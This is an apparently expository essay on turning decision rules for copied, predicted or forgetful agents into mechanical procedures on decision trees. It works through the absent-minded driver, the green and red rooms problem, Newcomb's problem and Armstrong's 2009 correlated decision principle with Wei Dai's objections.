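# Turning decision rules for duplicated agents into procedures for decision trees

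## Choices made by several copies, and what a mechanical rule must do

Decision theory studies how an agent with given preferences should choose when it is unsure of the result. Most of its textbook problems involve one agent who chooses once, but a smaller group involves several linked choices. Copies of one agent may run the same decision procedure in the same situation, one person may face a choice twice and forget the first time, or a predictor may already have worked out what the agent will do. "What should I do?" and "what should all of us do?" can then have different answers, and informal advice such as "decide as if for all your copies" often leaves open which answer to act on. In 2009 Wei Dai, who helped develop updateless decision theory (the view that one should follow the policy that was best before any observation), asked whether a rule of this kind could be precise enough to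 apply mechanically to a formal description of a problem.

### A small decision tree

A decision tree is a branching diagram of choices and chance events. Each path ends in a leaf with a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the agent. Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight and the agent has to call it. Correctly calling heads is worth 6, correctly calling tails is worth 4, and a wrong call is worth 0.

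```
                     coin
           heads 1/2  / \  tails 1/2
                     /   \
                    a.....b       (dotted line: one information set)
                   / \   / \
           call:  H   T H   T
        utility:  6   0 0   4
```

The top of the tree is a chance point, where the coin toss determines the branch. The agent chooses at *a* and *b*, which form one information set because it cannot tell them apart. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each information set, so a policy here is a single number *q*, the probability of calling heads. Its ex ante value is the sum of the leaves' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf from the top, which is ½ × 6*q* + ½ × 4(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. The best policy is always to call heads, which has a value of 3. An agent that could see the coin would have two information sets,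 could call each side correctly, and would get 5. The branches and payoffs are the same in both cases, so a complete description of the problem must also specify the information sets.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) states this in general form. Its decision problem consists of the possible histories (sequences of moves by the agent or by chance), a utility for every complete history, the points where chance moves, the probabilities of its moves, and a division of all remaining points into information sets. A policy must prescribe the same behaviour throughout an information set. Piccione and Rubinstein also allow trees that other authors had ruled out, in which a single path meets the same information set more than once, and they call this feature absentmindedness. Such a tree can represent forgetting, but they also recall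 an older interpretation by Isbell, in which the "agent" is an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different moments on one set of instructions. On that reading, a forgetful person and a team of copies can have the same tree.

### The driver, the rooms and the boxes

Piccione and Rubinstein's example is an absent-minded driver who sits in a bar late at night, planning his route home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (utility 0), the second leads home (4), and if he drives past both he ends up at a motel (1). At a junction, he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one. If he cannot randomise, he has two policies: always exit, for 0, or always continue, for 1. He therefore plans to continue. But when he reaches a junction following that plan, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting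 seems to have an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. His preferences have not changed, and he always knew he would reach a junction. If he can randomise, he can plan for more than 1 by exiting a third of the time, but he still has a reason to depart from the plan at a junction. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning and action stages do differ, and that no inconsistency follows.

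In the green and red rooms problem, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and makes 20 literal copies of a sleeping agent. On heads, 18 wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms; on tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter offers everyone in a green room a deal. If they all accept, each copy in a green room gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. The copies care about the total across all 20 rooms, and a dollar counts as one unit of utility. The copies in green rooms all give the same answer because they run the same procedure on the same evidence.

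In Newcomb's problem, the second decider is a predictor. The physicist William Newcomb devised the case, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor, which is very reliable, has already predicted the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

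| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Why the rooms call for care

If the copies in green rooms accept the deal, the total payoff is 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 on heads and 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 on tails. Before the coin lands, heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected total is −$20. An agent that could instruct its future copies at that point would tell them to refuse.

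Suppose one of the copies wakes up in a green room. Eighteen of the twenty copies see green on heads and only two on tails, so the copy raises its probability of heads from 50% to 90%. Accepting now looks worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60. Every copy in a green room does the same calculation and accepts, so the group takes a deal that loses $20 on average.

The arithmetic in both sums is correct. Their results still conflict if a single outside payoff, +1 on heads and −3 on tails, replaces all the money. The deal is then worth −1 beforehand and +0.6 to someone in a green room. So the conflict does not depend on the second sum counting neighbours' gains too often because green rooms are plentiful exactly when the deal pays. The copying doesn't matter much either. Suppose twenty ordinary people who care about their total winnings each draw one marble from a bucket, emptying it. A coin toss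 has decided whether the bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red, or 2 green and 18 red. Everyone who draws green is asked the same question. The figures are the same as before, and here almost anyone would agree that drawing a green marble is good evidence for the mostly green bucket.

That makes it hard to attribute the mistake to the 90% alone. The +$5.60 also depends on each person treating their own yes as if it decided the whole deal, which eighteen people do if the coin lands heads and only two do if it lands tails. A rule for such cases therefore has to specify both how probable each outcome is to someone inside the problem and what else changes when that person's answer changes.

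### What to hold fixed, and where one might be

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, and holds the acts of other copies fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are already settled, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the chance that it is full. Evidential decision theory instead evaluates an act by what to expect given that one does it, including what the other copies do. Someone who takes only the opaque box should expect about $1,000,000, and someone who takes both should expect about $1,000, so evidential decision theory favors taking only the opaque box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between efficacy and auspiciousness, or between producing a good outcome and receiving a sign of one. Defenders of causal decision theory grant that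 people who take one box end up richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality.

Causal and evidential decision theory can disagree even without an uncannily accurate predictor. Suppose two people who think alike face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each betrays under the causal theory but cooperates under the evidential theory, because cooperating is strong evidence that the other does too.

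On a tree, the causal and evidential versions differ in how many choice points a change of action affects. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the causal version, in which the agent changes its action at the current choice point and assumes that it follows its old policy at every other one, including those in the same information set. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) presents both versions. In the evidential one, the new behaviour applies throughout the information set and the old policy applies everywhere else. A causal driver therefore considers exiting only at the current junction, while an evidential driver considers exiting at both, in which case he would never reach the second.

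The theory of self-locating belief deals with how probable each position is. A self-locating belief is a belief about one's own place in the world, as opposed to what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares it to knowing where the "you are here" arrow goes on an otherwise complete map. For a decision tree, it is a probability distribution over the choice points an agent might currently be at, or over the copies it might be.

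The two main ways of assigning these probabilities get their names from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory between the wakings. On waking, thirders give heads a probability of one third and halfers give it one half. The general form of thirding gives each choice point credence in proportion to the expected number of times the agent reaches it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, state it as a formula, for a choice point *s* and a policy π:

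P(*s* | π) = E[#(*s*) | π] ÷ Σ E[#(*s*′) | π]

Here #(*s*) is the number of times *s* occurs in a history, and the sum runs over all choice points. A driver who continues half the time reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on half of them on average, so he assigns them probabilities of two thirds and one third. In the rooms example, the expected number of copies in green rooms is 9 from heads (half of 18) and 1 from tails, so a copy in a green room assigns heads a probability of 90%, as before.

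Double halving keeps the prior odds between whole histories that contain one's observation, regardless of how many copies each history contains. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a double halver assigns heads a probability of one half on waking and keeps it there after learning that this is her first waking. Someone sees green whether the coin lands heads or tails, so a double halver in a green room leaves the probability of heads at 50%. If she also assumes that all the copies in green rooms answer as she does, she values the deal at −$20, the same as beforehand. A thirder who makes the same assumption values it at +$5.60. For this reason, *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* pairs evidential decision theory with a general form of double halving, and causal decision theory with thirding. It treats each pair as a single standard, alongside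 the standard of highest ex ante value.

Two people who both call themselves halfers can give different probabilities in a new problem. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, points out that halfers disagree about how to extend their position beyond Sleeping Beauty, and that some never give a full generalisation.

### Wei Dai's request

In reply to a proposal for dividing credit among deciders whose choices are correlated, Wei Dai asked whether its author could formalise the rule enough for someone to translate a problem into a formal representation and then apply the rule mechanically. He thought the wording was too ambiguous for a reader to tell what the rule implied in a given problem. A commenter on Wei Dai's own post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, which shares its title with Aumann, Hart and Perry's paper, made the same objection to timeless decision theory, on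 which an agent answers as though it controlled every decision process similar to its own.

He named two possible representations, a decision tree and a world program. A world program is code that computes the outcome and calls the agent's decision procedure wherever a copy or prediction of the agent occurs. Wei Dai's short program for the driver calls the procedure for the first junction and sets the payoff to 0 if the result is "exit". Otherwise, it calls the procedure again for the second junction and sets the payoff to 4 or 1, depending on the result.

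A mechanical rule needs a fixed input format, so everything the rule uses must be in the description before anyone applies it. "Decide as if for all your copies" fails this requirement even in the rooms. It does not specify whether "all" includes the copies in red, who get no question, whether the agent should use 50% or 90%, or whose money counts. A copy in green that cares only about its own room gains $1 from an accepted deal however the coin fell, so the deal is good for that copy. Turning the story into a tree or a program still takes judgement. Wei Dai's request applies after that step. If two people disagree about the rooms, they should be able to trace the disagreement to a difference between their trees.

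The other requirement is an output that needs no further judgement, which precise definitions alone do not guarantee. Suppose the rule is to follow a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if no single departure from it looks better to an agent who expects to follow it everywhere else. Cooper and colleagues note that a problem may have several ratifiable policies or none, and both happen in the problems above for a causal agent who uses thirding. In the rooms problem, a copy that expects the others in green rooms to accept expects to gain $5.60 by accepting, so universal acceptance is ratifiable. If it expects them to refuse, its own answer makes no difference, so universal refusal is ratifiable too. The rule therefore allows both a policy worth −$20 and one worth nothing. The driver without a coin to toss has no ratifiable policy. If he expects always to continue, exiting now looks better.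 If he expects always to exit, he can be sure he is at the first junction, where he would do better to drive on and take the next exit home.

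## The 2009 rule that shared credit among correlated deciders

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong made the proposal that prompted Wei Dai's request, posting it on the forum LessWrong on 23 September 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky had recently described the green and red rooms problem there, and seemed to Armstrong ready to give up reasoning from which copy one is. Armstrong wanted to keep that reasoning, including the 90% probability that a copy in a green room assigns to heads, and still have the copy refuse the deal. He proposed changing how much of the deal each copy credits to its own answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already suggested dividing responsibility for a joint result among those who bring it about.

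### One chance in N of deciding for everyone

Armstrong called his rule the correlated decision principle. It applies to each member of a group of *N* individuals whose decisions are perfectly correlated, meaning they all decide alike. Each member should reason as if they had a 1/*N* chance of being the group's dictator, whose decision applies to everyone, and an (*N* − 1)/*N* chance of having their decision ignored.

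Armstrong supported this with an imaginary procedure called the dictator filter. *N* people each decide in secret. An organiser opens one decision at random, applies it to the whole group and discards the rest, then alters everyone's memory so that each person believes the chosen decision was their own. Someone who faces the filter therefore has one chance in *N* of deciding for all. If the people were going to decide alike anyway, the filter changes nothing, because whichever decision the organiser opens is the one they all made. He concluded that perfectly correlated deciders should reason as they would with the filter in place.

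A commenter objected that people whose decisions are perfectly correlated each decide for the group, because everyone else does whatever they do, so each has a 100% chance of being the dictator. The commenter also thought the argument proved too much. After the filter, everyone remembers making the winning decision, even if the group initially disagreed, so the same reasoning seems to make perfect correlation equivalent to a filter on *uncorrelated* decisions. Armstrong replied that people know beforehand that their vote has only one chance in *N* of counting, and that the memory step was not really needed.

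His reply deals with the memories but doesn't answer the 100% objection. Under the filter, if only one person changes their answer, the change matters one time in *N*. If everyone's answers change together, it matters every time, with or without the filter. The thought experiment can't show which comparison a correlated decider should make, because the filter gives the same results as no filter only when everyone decides alike, and the 1/*N* comes from imagining that one person decides differently.

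### The rooms and the driver under the principle

In the rooms problem, the principle divides the group's $12 on heads among 18 deciders and its −$52 on tails between 2. A copy in a green room that assigns heads 90% therefore values acceptance at

0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = 0.6 − 2.6 = −$2

and refuses. The division works because thirding weights each side of the coin by the number of deciders on it, and the principle divides by the same number. What remains is an even-odds comparison of $12 with −$52, scaled down by a constant. The expected number of copies in green rooms is 10, and −$2 is a tenth of the −$20 that the deal is worth before the coin lands. Bostrom's suggestion concerned the version with a single outside payoff of +1 or −3, and there the same sum gives 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, again a tenth of the value beforehand.

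A copy that accepts the 100% objection but keeps its 90% probability again calculates an expected value of +$5.60 and takes the deal. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a later post on combining evidential decision theory with this kind of updating, lists double-counting among the objections that some people consider decisive.

The driver took more work. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at a junction. With the payoffs of 0, 4 and 1 from before, the ex ante value is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², or 4*p* − 3*p*². It peaks at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. At a junction, thirding gives him probability 1/(1 + *p*) of being at the first and *p*/(1 + *p*) of being at the second. He expects 4*p* − 3*p*² if he is at the first and 4 − 3*p* if he is at the second, so on average he expects

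[(4*p* − 3*p*²) + *p*(4 − 3*p*)] ÷ (1 + *p*) = 2(4*p* − 3*p*²) ÷ (1 + *p*)

This peaks near *p* = 0.53. A driver who maximised it would average about 1.28 per trip instead of 1.33. A commenter on *The Absent-Minded Driver* explained that the formula double-counts trips that pass both junctions, since those involve two decisions but yield only one payoff. The commenter thought the formula was right for a driver who accepts a separate bet on his payoff at every junction, because a trip past both then settles two bets.

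Armstrong removed the unwanted factors one at a time. A dictator would decide the behaviour at both junctions, and a driver exists at the first with probability 1 and at the second with probability *p*, so he multiplied by 1 + *p*. Two individuals share the decision, so he divided by 2. That leaves the ex ante value and the answer 2/3. (The last formula in his post has a minus sign where it needs a plus. Taken literally, *p*² − 4*p*(1 − *p*) is highest when the driver always continues.)

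### What the wording left open

Wei Dai asked why *N* should be 2 when the number of drivers is random, since nobody reaches the second junction if the driver exits at the first. Armstrong answered that the number is exactly two in the sense that one has some probability of being either driver, even though the second may not exist. He admitted that this was not fully rigorous and that the principle needed more examples.

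His answer doesn't fit his own treatment of the rooms. There he set *N* to the number of copies that would actually be deciding, which is 18 or 2 depending on the coin. If *N* instead counts everyone a copy in a green room might be, it is 20 whichever way the coin lands, because there are eighteen possible deciders from heads and two from tails. The deal is then worth 0.9 × 12/20 − 0.1 × 52/20 = +$0.28 to each copy, and they all accept it. The principle's wording allows both ways of counting, and copies should refuse the deal under the first but accept it under the second.

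Counting *N* for the driver as it was counted for the rooms also gives the wrong answer. *N* is then 1 on a trip that ends at the first exit and 2 on every other trip. Dividing each payoff by *N* and averaging with the thirding probabilities gives (4*p* − 3*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which still peaks near 0.53. Dividing by *N* removes the factor of 2, but the peak moves to 2/3 only after multiplying by 1 + *p*, a step that the statement of the principle doesn't call for.

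Armstrong noticed a symptom of this himself in the same exchange, where he called it a puzzle that his principle gave a total expectation for the driver and an individual expectation for the rooms. The total is the individual expectation multiplied by the expected number of deciders. In the rooms that number is 10 whatever the copies answer, so they should refuse on either figure, −$2 each or −$20 in total. For the driver it is 1 + *p*, which depends on his own policy. A driver who exits more often creates fewer deciders to share the payoff, so the individual figure favours exiting more than the total does. Someone applying the principle mechanically would therefore have to know which figure to maximise.

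### Splitting, weighting and adding up

Armstrong's response to Wei Dai, *Correlated decision making* (Armstrong, 2009), appeared three days after the first post. Its full title announces a complete theory, though the opening line concedes that the title probably deserves a question mark. The dictator is gone, and in his place there is a procedure with three steps:

1. Split the utility of each outcome among the decisions it needs. If an outcome needs *N* correlated decisions, credit each with 1/*N* of it.
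2. Find the probability that each decision actually happens.
3. Multiply each decision's expected credit by that probability, and add the results.

For a driver with payoffs *x* at the first exit, *y* at the second and *z* for driving past both, the ex ante value is

*R* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *p*(1 − *p*)*y* + *p*²*z*

Leaving at the first exit takes one decision, so the driver at the first junction gets full credit for *x*. The other two outcomes take two decisions each, so he gets half the credit for them, and his expected credit is (1 − *p*)*x* + [*p*(1 − *p*)*y* + *p*²*z*]/2. The expected credit of a driver at the second junction is [(1 − *p*)*y* + *pz*]/2. The first driver exists with probability 1 and the second with probability *p*, so the total expected credit is the first amount plus *p* times the second, which equals *R*.

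In the rooms problem, Armstrong counts twenty possible deciders, each of whom exists with probability ½. Eighteen of them have a credit of 12/18 and two have a credit of −52/2, so the expected total is ½ × (12 − 52) = −$20. *N* now belongs to an outcome instead of a group, which settles Wei Dai's question about *N* because nobody has to decide how many drivers there are. The third step also settles Armstrong's own puzzle about total and individual expectations by specifying a total.

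The same procedure handles Newcomb's problem if the predictor's decision to fill the opaque box counts as a second correlated decision. With a perfect predictor, taking the opaque box alone credits $500,000 to each of the two decisions, and taking both boxes credits $500 to each. Both decisions happen for certain, so the totals are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Armstrong had also faced a question about predictors that simulate the agent. An agent facing such a predictor has probability ½ of being the simulation, whereas an agent facing an ordinary predictor knows that it is the one choosing the boxes. The procedure uses only the probability that each decider exists, not which decider the agent is, so it gives the same result for both kinds of predictor. The post then covers unreliable predictors and a driver who sees a coloured light at each junction.

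The first step is still ambiguous. Suppose the experimenter changes the rules so that a single acceptance is enough to trigger the deal. All the copies in green rooms answer alike, so the results don't change, and the deal is still worth −$20. But the outcome now requires only one decision, so the procedure, read literally, credits each of the eighteen copies with the full $12 and each of the two with the full −$52. The total becomes ½ × (18 × 12 − 2 × 52) = +$56. To block this reading, the rule must require that the credits for an outcome add up to the outcome's utility.

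### Any shares that add up to one

Given that requirement, the equal split is unnecessary. Wei Dai showed this in the comments on *Correlated decision making* by writing out two other ways of assigning responsibility. One gives full credit for an outcome to the highest decision in the decision tree, and the other to the lowest. Both yield *R*. The table applies all three to the driver's usual payoffs of 0, 4 and 1.

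| Who gets the credit | First driver's credit | Second driver's credit, if he exists | First credit + *p* × second credit | *p* that maximises the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both equally | (4*p* − 3*p*²)/2 | (4 − 3*p*)/2 | 4*p* − 3*p*² | 2/3 |
| The first decider | 4*p* − 3*p*² | 0 | 4*p* − 3*p*² | 2/3 |
| The last decider | 0 | 4 − 3*p* | 4*p* − 3*p*² | 2/3 |

The result holds for any tree. Let *u* be the utility of a history and *sᵢ* the share of it that goes to decider *i*, which is 0 in histories where *i* does not exist. Then

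Σ P(*i* exists) × E[*sᵢu* | *i* exists] = E[(Σ *sᵢ*) × *u*] = E[*u*]

whenever the shares in each history add up to 1. The procedure takes every outcome's utility apart and then puts it back together, and ends with the ex ante value of the policy. Shares of 3 and −2 would do as well as ½ and ½. The one exception is a history without any decisions in it, where there is nobody to credit, but no policy can affect such a history anyway.

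Commenters on *The Absent-Minded Driver* had already come close to this. One suggested correcting for the double count by counting the payoff at only one junction, and showed that either junction would work. Since the first exit pays 0, this matches Wei Dai's two alternatives. Another left the payoffs undivided, adding the full expectation at the first junction to *p* times the full expectation at the second, and still reached 2/3. That works only because the first exit, the one outcome reached after a single decision, pays 0. If it paid 1, the best policy would be to continue with probability 1/2, but the undivided sum would peak at *p* = 7/12 because it counts the first exit once and everything else twice. Armstrong's first step, requiring shares that add up to 1, therefore prevents a real mistake, but requiring the shares to be equal prevents no others.

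The shares start to matter when a driver maximises only his own credit. Suppose he thinks each junction equally likely, whatever his policy, and picks a single *p* for both. Under equal shares, his expected credit is (4 + *p* − 3*p*²)/4, which is highest at *p* = 1/6. His best choice is 2/3 if the first decider gets all the credit and 0 if the last decider does, in which case he always exits and gets nothing. With thirding probabilities, all three schemes give the same expected credit, (4*p* − 3*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest at *p* ≈ 0.53. Only the sum over both drivers, with the weights unchanged, reliably recovers the best plan.

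### Weights that are not probabilities

Wei Dai also criticized those weights, 1 and *p*, because they add up to more than 1 unless the driver always exits, so the calculation does not compute an expected utility for a driver who is unsure where he is. The second step of Armstrong's procedure, which he had described as an implicit use of thirding, uses the expected number of times the driver reaches each junction. Thirding starts from the same numbers but divides them by their total. At *p* = 2/3 the total is 5/3, which gives credences of 60% and 40%. But the total changes with *p*, so a driver who divides by it before choosing his policy gets 0.53 again.

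In the discussion of *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai had said that updateless decision theory makes the right choice but never uses the probability of being at the first junction, which he found unsatisfying as an account of what the driver believes. He wanted a general algorithm that would choose correctly and, if possible, make sense of that probability. Armstrong's procedure does not use it either. Wei Dai concluded that "contribution" and "responsibility" added complexity without apparent benefit, and asked Armstrong what advantage his proposal had over updateless decision theory.

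Armstrong replied that he had known about the other ways of sharing credit but had left them out because they all gave the same result. He gave three examples, each with ten people. In the first, each person causes everyone in the group to receive £10. In the second, each causes £100 to go to themselves, and in the third, each causes £100 to go to the next person. If all ten act alike, everyone ends up with £100 in all three cases, so he had picked the simplest model. On the weights, he said the calculation was a sum of expected utilities, one gained from each driver.

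His examples also show when credit would make a difference. Suppose acting costs each person £50. Someone who holds the other nine fixed and cares only about their own money gets back £10, £100 or nothing by acting, depending on the example, so they act only when they get the £100. Someone who expects all ten to make the same choice gets back £100 for their £50 in every example. Who caused which payment therefore matters only to the first person, but Armstrong's procedure was meant for deciders like the second.

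He wrote that if updateless decision theory gave the same answers, his approach had no advantage, though some people might find it conceptually easier and others harder. His later theory of such cases started from updateless decision theory instead.

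## Drawing the tree and putting utilities on its leaves

Users of Armstrong's procedure had to judge who counts as a decider and how many decisions an outcome needs. Someone using a decision tree makes both judgements while drawing it, before applying any rule, because the tree lists every choice point and has a single utility on every leaf.

### The formal tree

Piccione and Rubinstein write a decision problem as a list (*H*, *u*, *C*, *ρ*, *I*), which stands for the histories, the utilities of the complete ones, the points where chance moves, the probabilities of its moves, and the information sets. *H* is finite and includes the empty history at the top of the tree, and if a sequence of moves is in *H*, so is every shorter sequence that begins it. If *A*(*h*) is the set of moves available after *h*, then

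*A*(*h*) = *A*(*h*′) whenever *h* and *h*′ are in the same information set.

If two nodes offered different options, the agent could tell them apart. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* points out that the agent always knows the whole tree and is unsure only of its place in it.

The agent's experience at a history *h*, written exp(*h*), is the sequence of information sets it has met and actions it has taken on the way to *h*, ending with its current information set. A problem has perfect recall if exp(*h*) = exp(*h*′) for every two histories *h* and *h*′ in the same information set, and imperfect recall otherwise. It has absentmindedness if some history passes through the same information set more than once.

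The agent that calls an unseen coin has perfect recall. It can't tell its two choice points apart, but its experience is the same at both, so it has forgotten nothing. If *J* is the absent-minded driver's information set, his experience is (*J*) at the first junction and (*J*, continue, *J*) at the second, so he has imperfect recall. He is also absentminded, because both junctions lie on one path. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) distinguishes two milder kinds of forgetting. In one, the player forgets only which action she took, and in the other she forgets a signal she received.

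### Folding copies into one player

In *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014), Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, used trees of this kind as a simplified model of updateless decision theory. The driver's problem already has this form. For problems with several people, he treated them all as one player, placed their choice points in sequence, and grouped the points into information sets according to what each person observes. The solution is the policy with the highest ex ante value, where a policy may randomise independently at each choice point. Game theorists treat teams similarly. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team whose members cannot communicate as a single "meta-player" that forgets.

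The same steps turn the green and red rooms into a tree. The copies in red rooms aren't asked a question, so they have no choice points. The copies in green rooms answer one after another, eighteen of them if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

```
                    yes      yes      yes       yes
       heads 1/2     
          /------ g1 ---- g2 ---- ... ---- g18 ---- +12
    coin
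          \------ t1 ---- t2 ---- -52
       tails 1/2
                    yes      yes

    (all choice points: one information set;
     every path containing a "no" ends at 0)
```

In the story the copies answer at the same moment. Putting them in order changes nothing, because they share an information set and so no copy can react to another's answer. If each copy accepts with probability *q*, the deal goes through with probability *q*¹⁸ on heads and *q*² on tails, and the ex ante value is

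½ × 12*q*¹⁸ − ½ × 52*q*² = 6*q*¹⁸ − 26*q*²

This is −20 when everyone accepts and negative for every *q* above 0, so the best policy is to refuse.

The full tree is much larger than the diagram because every copy still answers after another has refused. It has 2¹⁸ + 2² = 262,148 leaves, and all but two have utility 0. Ending each path at the first "no", when the deal is already off, would preserve every policy's ex ante value but could change the copies' beliefs. If a copy expected the others to refuse, only one choice point would be reached on each side of the coin, and thirding would give heads 50% instead of 90%.

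Someone who draws the tree also has to decide what happens when the copies disagree, even if the story doesn't specify this. The leaves with mixed answers make no difference to copies that never randomise, since such copies all give the same answer. But they matter in the variant where a single acceptance triggers the deal and each copy randomises independently. If each accepts about 4.5% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 56% on heads and only 9% on tails. That policy gains about $1.09 on average, although universal acceptance still loses $20.

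Folding also gives everyone the same policy. The economist Itzhak Gilboa instead split the absent-minded driver into two agents, either of whom might act first. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out that Gilboa's game has an extra equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The driver then gets home half the time and averages 2, whereas no policy in the original tree gives him more than 4/3. This equilibrium requires the two agents to behave differently, which copies running one procedure on the same evidence cannot do, so the folded tree is right to leave it out for copies.

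### Predictions as choice points

Newcomb's problem has only one human decision, but a tree for it can include an earlier choice point for the prediction. At that point, the predictor runs the agent's procedure, or works out what it would return, and fills the opaque box accordingly.

```
                          s  (inside the prediction)
              one box    / \    both boxes
              box full  /   \   box empty
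                       /     \
                      r.......r'
                     / \     / \
           take:  one  both  one  both

    utility:  one box,    box full    1,000,000
              both boxes, box full    1,001,000
              one box,    box empty           0
              both boxes, box empty       1,000

    (s, r and r': one information set)
```

Let *p* be the probability of taking one box. The opaque box is full with probability *p*, and the agent also takes the $1,000 with probability 1 − *p*, so the value is

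1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

which is highest at *p* = 1. The information set does all the work here. If *s* had an information set of its own, the best policy would take one box at *s* and both boxes afterwards, for $1,001,000. If *s* were a chance point that filled the box with a fixed probability *f*, the value would be 1,000,000*f* + 1,000(1 − *p*), and the agent should always take both. Someone who favours two boxes and someone who favours one can therefore find their disagreement at a single point of the tree.

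Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*, shows even more clearly that a prediction needs its own choice point. Omega, an imaginary honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega has now told the agent that the coin landed tails and asked for the money.

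```
                       coin
            heads 1/2  / \  tails 1/2
                      /   \
      (prediction)   s.....a   (real request)
                    / \   / \
                 pay  no pay  no
       utility: 10,000 0 -100  0
```

Without *s*, the heads branch would end in a leaf with no fixed utility, because the payment there depends on what the agent would do on a branch that didn't happen, while *u* assigns one number to each history, whatever the policy. Adding *s* turns that dependence into an ordinary move. If the agent pays with probability *p*, the value is ½ × 10,000*p* − ½ × 100*p* = 4,950*p*, so it should pay. No path passes through the information set twice, and the tree has perfect recall and the same shape as the tree for calling an unseen coin.

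This neat result depends on an odd claim about what the agent observes. *s* and *a* belong together only if the agent in the prediction also hears Omega announce tails, although the real coin has landed heads. So an agent that hears the announcement must treat it as something it would hear however the coin landed. According to cousin_it, some people are content with such a point, while others feel that it raises confusing questions about the nature of observation.

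For computing ex ante values, the objection matters little if the predictor is infallible and the agent doesn't randomise. The payoffs then depend only on what the agent's procedure would return, not on whether the predictor learned this by simulation, by proof or by studying the agent's character. In some problems, the agent also really does make the earlier choice. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of developers who test an AI system in simulated environments before they deploy it. The test works only if the system can't distinguish simulation from deployment and doesn't remember earlier tests.

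To apply a rule that uses self-locating beliefs, however, we need to know how the predictor works. Under thirding, the agent's probability of being inside the prediction is ½ if the predictor ran one simulation, 100/101 if the predictor ran a hundred and used the first, and 0 if the predictor relied on a character reference.

Scott Garrabrant described a further difficulty, with randomising, in the comments on cousin_it's post. Suppose Omega simulates a deterministic program and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts the program will not pick. The program can never win. On a tree where the predicted choice and the real one share an information set but randomise separately, a policy of picking each box half the time wins half the time. That tree assumes the agent has a source of randomness that Omega can't predict. The assumption is easy to miss in the Newcomb tree, because the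 contents of the two boxes add up and the value is the same whether or not the prediction matches the agent's coin tosses.

The tree also depends on what the simulated agent sees. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent has one information set for seeing the million and another for seeing an empty box. cousin_it notes that in the original formulation of this variant, the simulated agent sees both boxes full, so the earlier choice point belongs to the information set for seeing the million. An agent that takes one box on seeing the million gets it, and an agent that would take both never sees it. The agent can't create a contradiction by doing the opposite of what was predicted.

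cousin_it thought the model had too little detail if Omega used a "logical coin", such as a digit of π, which the agent could check by a long calculation. A commenter, lackofcheese, drew the same tree for this case with even odds on the digit. cousin_it agreed that the diagram gave the right answer, but replied that one of its two branches was logically impossible and that nobody had explained what a probability over such branches meant. The commenter accepted that a diagram settles which policy is best *for that diagram*, and that one still needs a theory of why it should be drawn one way and not another.

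### What a finished tree leaves open

Joseph Halpern's *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997) argues that a tree can be ambiguous even after someone has drawn it. It uses another example from Piccione and Rubinstein, which Halpern and Pass call the match-nature game in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (2022). Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees which. The agent can then stop or go on. If it goes on, it forgets what chance did and has to call left or right.

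| Chance moved | Stop | Go on and call left | Go on and call right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best policy is to stop after left, and to go on after right and then call right. Its expected utility is ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. If chance moves left, however, this policy gives 2, and the agent could get 3 by switching to a new plan of going on and calling left. An agent that switches whenever chance moves left, and otherwise keeps to its plan, averages ½ × 3 + ½ × 4 = 3.5. No policy on the tree achieves that average, because it requires different calls at two points in the same information set.

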